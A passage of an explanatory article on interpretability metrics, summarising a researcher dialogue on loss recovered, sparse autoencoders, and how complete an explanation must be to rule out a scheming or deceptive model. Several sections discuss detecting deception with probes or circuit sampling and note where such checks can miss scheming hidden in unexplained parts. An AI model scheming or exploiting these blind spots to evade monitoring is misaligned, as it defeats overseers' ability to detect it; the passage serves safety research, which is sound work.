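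### Perfect reconstruction without understanding

An explanation can also score highly without explaining anything. For example, a researcher can split a network's activations into its individual neurons. Replacing each activation with the list of its neurons' values changes nothing, so this split scores 100% for loss recovered, equivalent compute and equivalent size. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher has decomposed the network but hasn't described what its components do.

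Any score based on loss needs to be paired with a measure of simplicity, such as the number of pieces in use on each token or the length of the description. Nanda expected a trade-off in which a large enough part of a model will always recover 80% of the performance, so the interesting question is whether a small part can. In the comments, Rohin Shah noted that existing circuit-finding methods have to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99% of the loss, even for a single behaviour. The trade-off was steep in the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which recovered 82% of the pretraining compute with every piece switched on, but only 12% with about 2% of the pieces on at each position.

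Shlegeris pointed out that even if a few attention heads account for a behaviour, someone still has to show that the description of those heads fits what they do. The pieces identified may also be the wrong ones for explaining the behaviour. Lucius Bushnaq gave the example of a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw from those numbers. An SAE trained on the later layers might find one direction for "giraffe" and another for "elephant". It could reconstruct the activations well with few directions active, but the later layers contain no concept of a giraffe, so an explanation of how the network draws would need the fifty numbers.

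Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models differ from this network because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. An SAE has too few directions to give every case of every task its own, so it may have to use the variables the model uses. Sam Marks reported an experiment on a related worry, that SAEs pick up patterns in the text which the model never learned. He and his collaborators trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights. Most directions from the random copy had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded only to particular tokens. SAEs therefore do pick up something the model has learned, but the experiment doesn't show that the model computes with the same variables.

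### How complete an explanation has to be

The necessary score depends on what the explanation is for. Proving that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour is the hardest case. Nanda thought that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would need a standard of about 99.9%, and he was pessimistic about the approach. Greenblatt argued that whatever researchers leave unexplained could contain the scheming, and that even a program that explained everything might be so large that its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. He thought it unlikely that interpretability would ever shift his odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. A shift that large would reduce a 10% chance of scheming to about 1%.

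Roger Dearnaley suggested in the comments that a sample might be enough. If scheming changed at least 1% of a model's circuits, and researchers could recognise an affected circuit, then examining 300 random circuits would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the circuits researchers can explain are usually the easier ones rather than a random sample, so a model that is 90% explained may have all its affected circuits in the other 10%.

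Finding signs of deception is easier than ruling it out. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, suggested checking whether neurons associated with deception become active when a model answers an innocent question. This would miss many cases but could still give a warning. Greenblatt thought a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, would work better and wouldn't require an explanation of the model.

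Marks believed that most researchers don't need to explain nearly all of a model's performance. His example was a model with one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this". If the two agree on every example that researchers can label, a probe may learn the wrong one. A rough understanding of the model could help, for instance by showing that one feature depends on social reasoning. Greenblatt worried that researchers would instead find some 30,000 features that all look a little like truth, with no way to choose among them. If he is right, researchers need a precise understanding of the features that matter, though not necessarily an explanation of 99% of the loss.

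Shah was also unconvinced that useful work needs a score of 99%. John Wentworth considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard, but he applied it to claims that a small set of variables determines some outcome. Such a claim can be useful long before anyone has explained the whole model. Shah suspected that current explanations fall short because models are messy at that level of detail, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods.

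Greenblatt also named a result well short of 99% that would impress him. Researchers would explain parts of GPT-2 medium well enough that, if they did the same for every part, the model would perform as well as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small has about 35% as many parameters as GPT-2 medium, so the target is an equivalent size of about 35%. Only explanations that people can understand would count, which excludes the trivial solution of using the network's own neurons.

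Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models fully. He now sees interpretability as one useful safety tool among many, with a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

The weight-sparse models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained at OpenAI make it more realistic to explain a single behaviour almost completely, but they require a lot of extra compute and have so far been small.

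A tool that watches a model for signs of deception should be judged by how often it catches deception and how often it raises a false alarm. In the comments, Greenblatt distinguished this kind of reliability from his 99% figure, which referred to how much of the loss an explanation covers. He said the right reliability for a practical task could be much higher or much lower.
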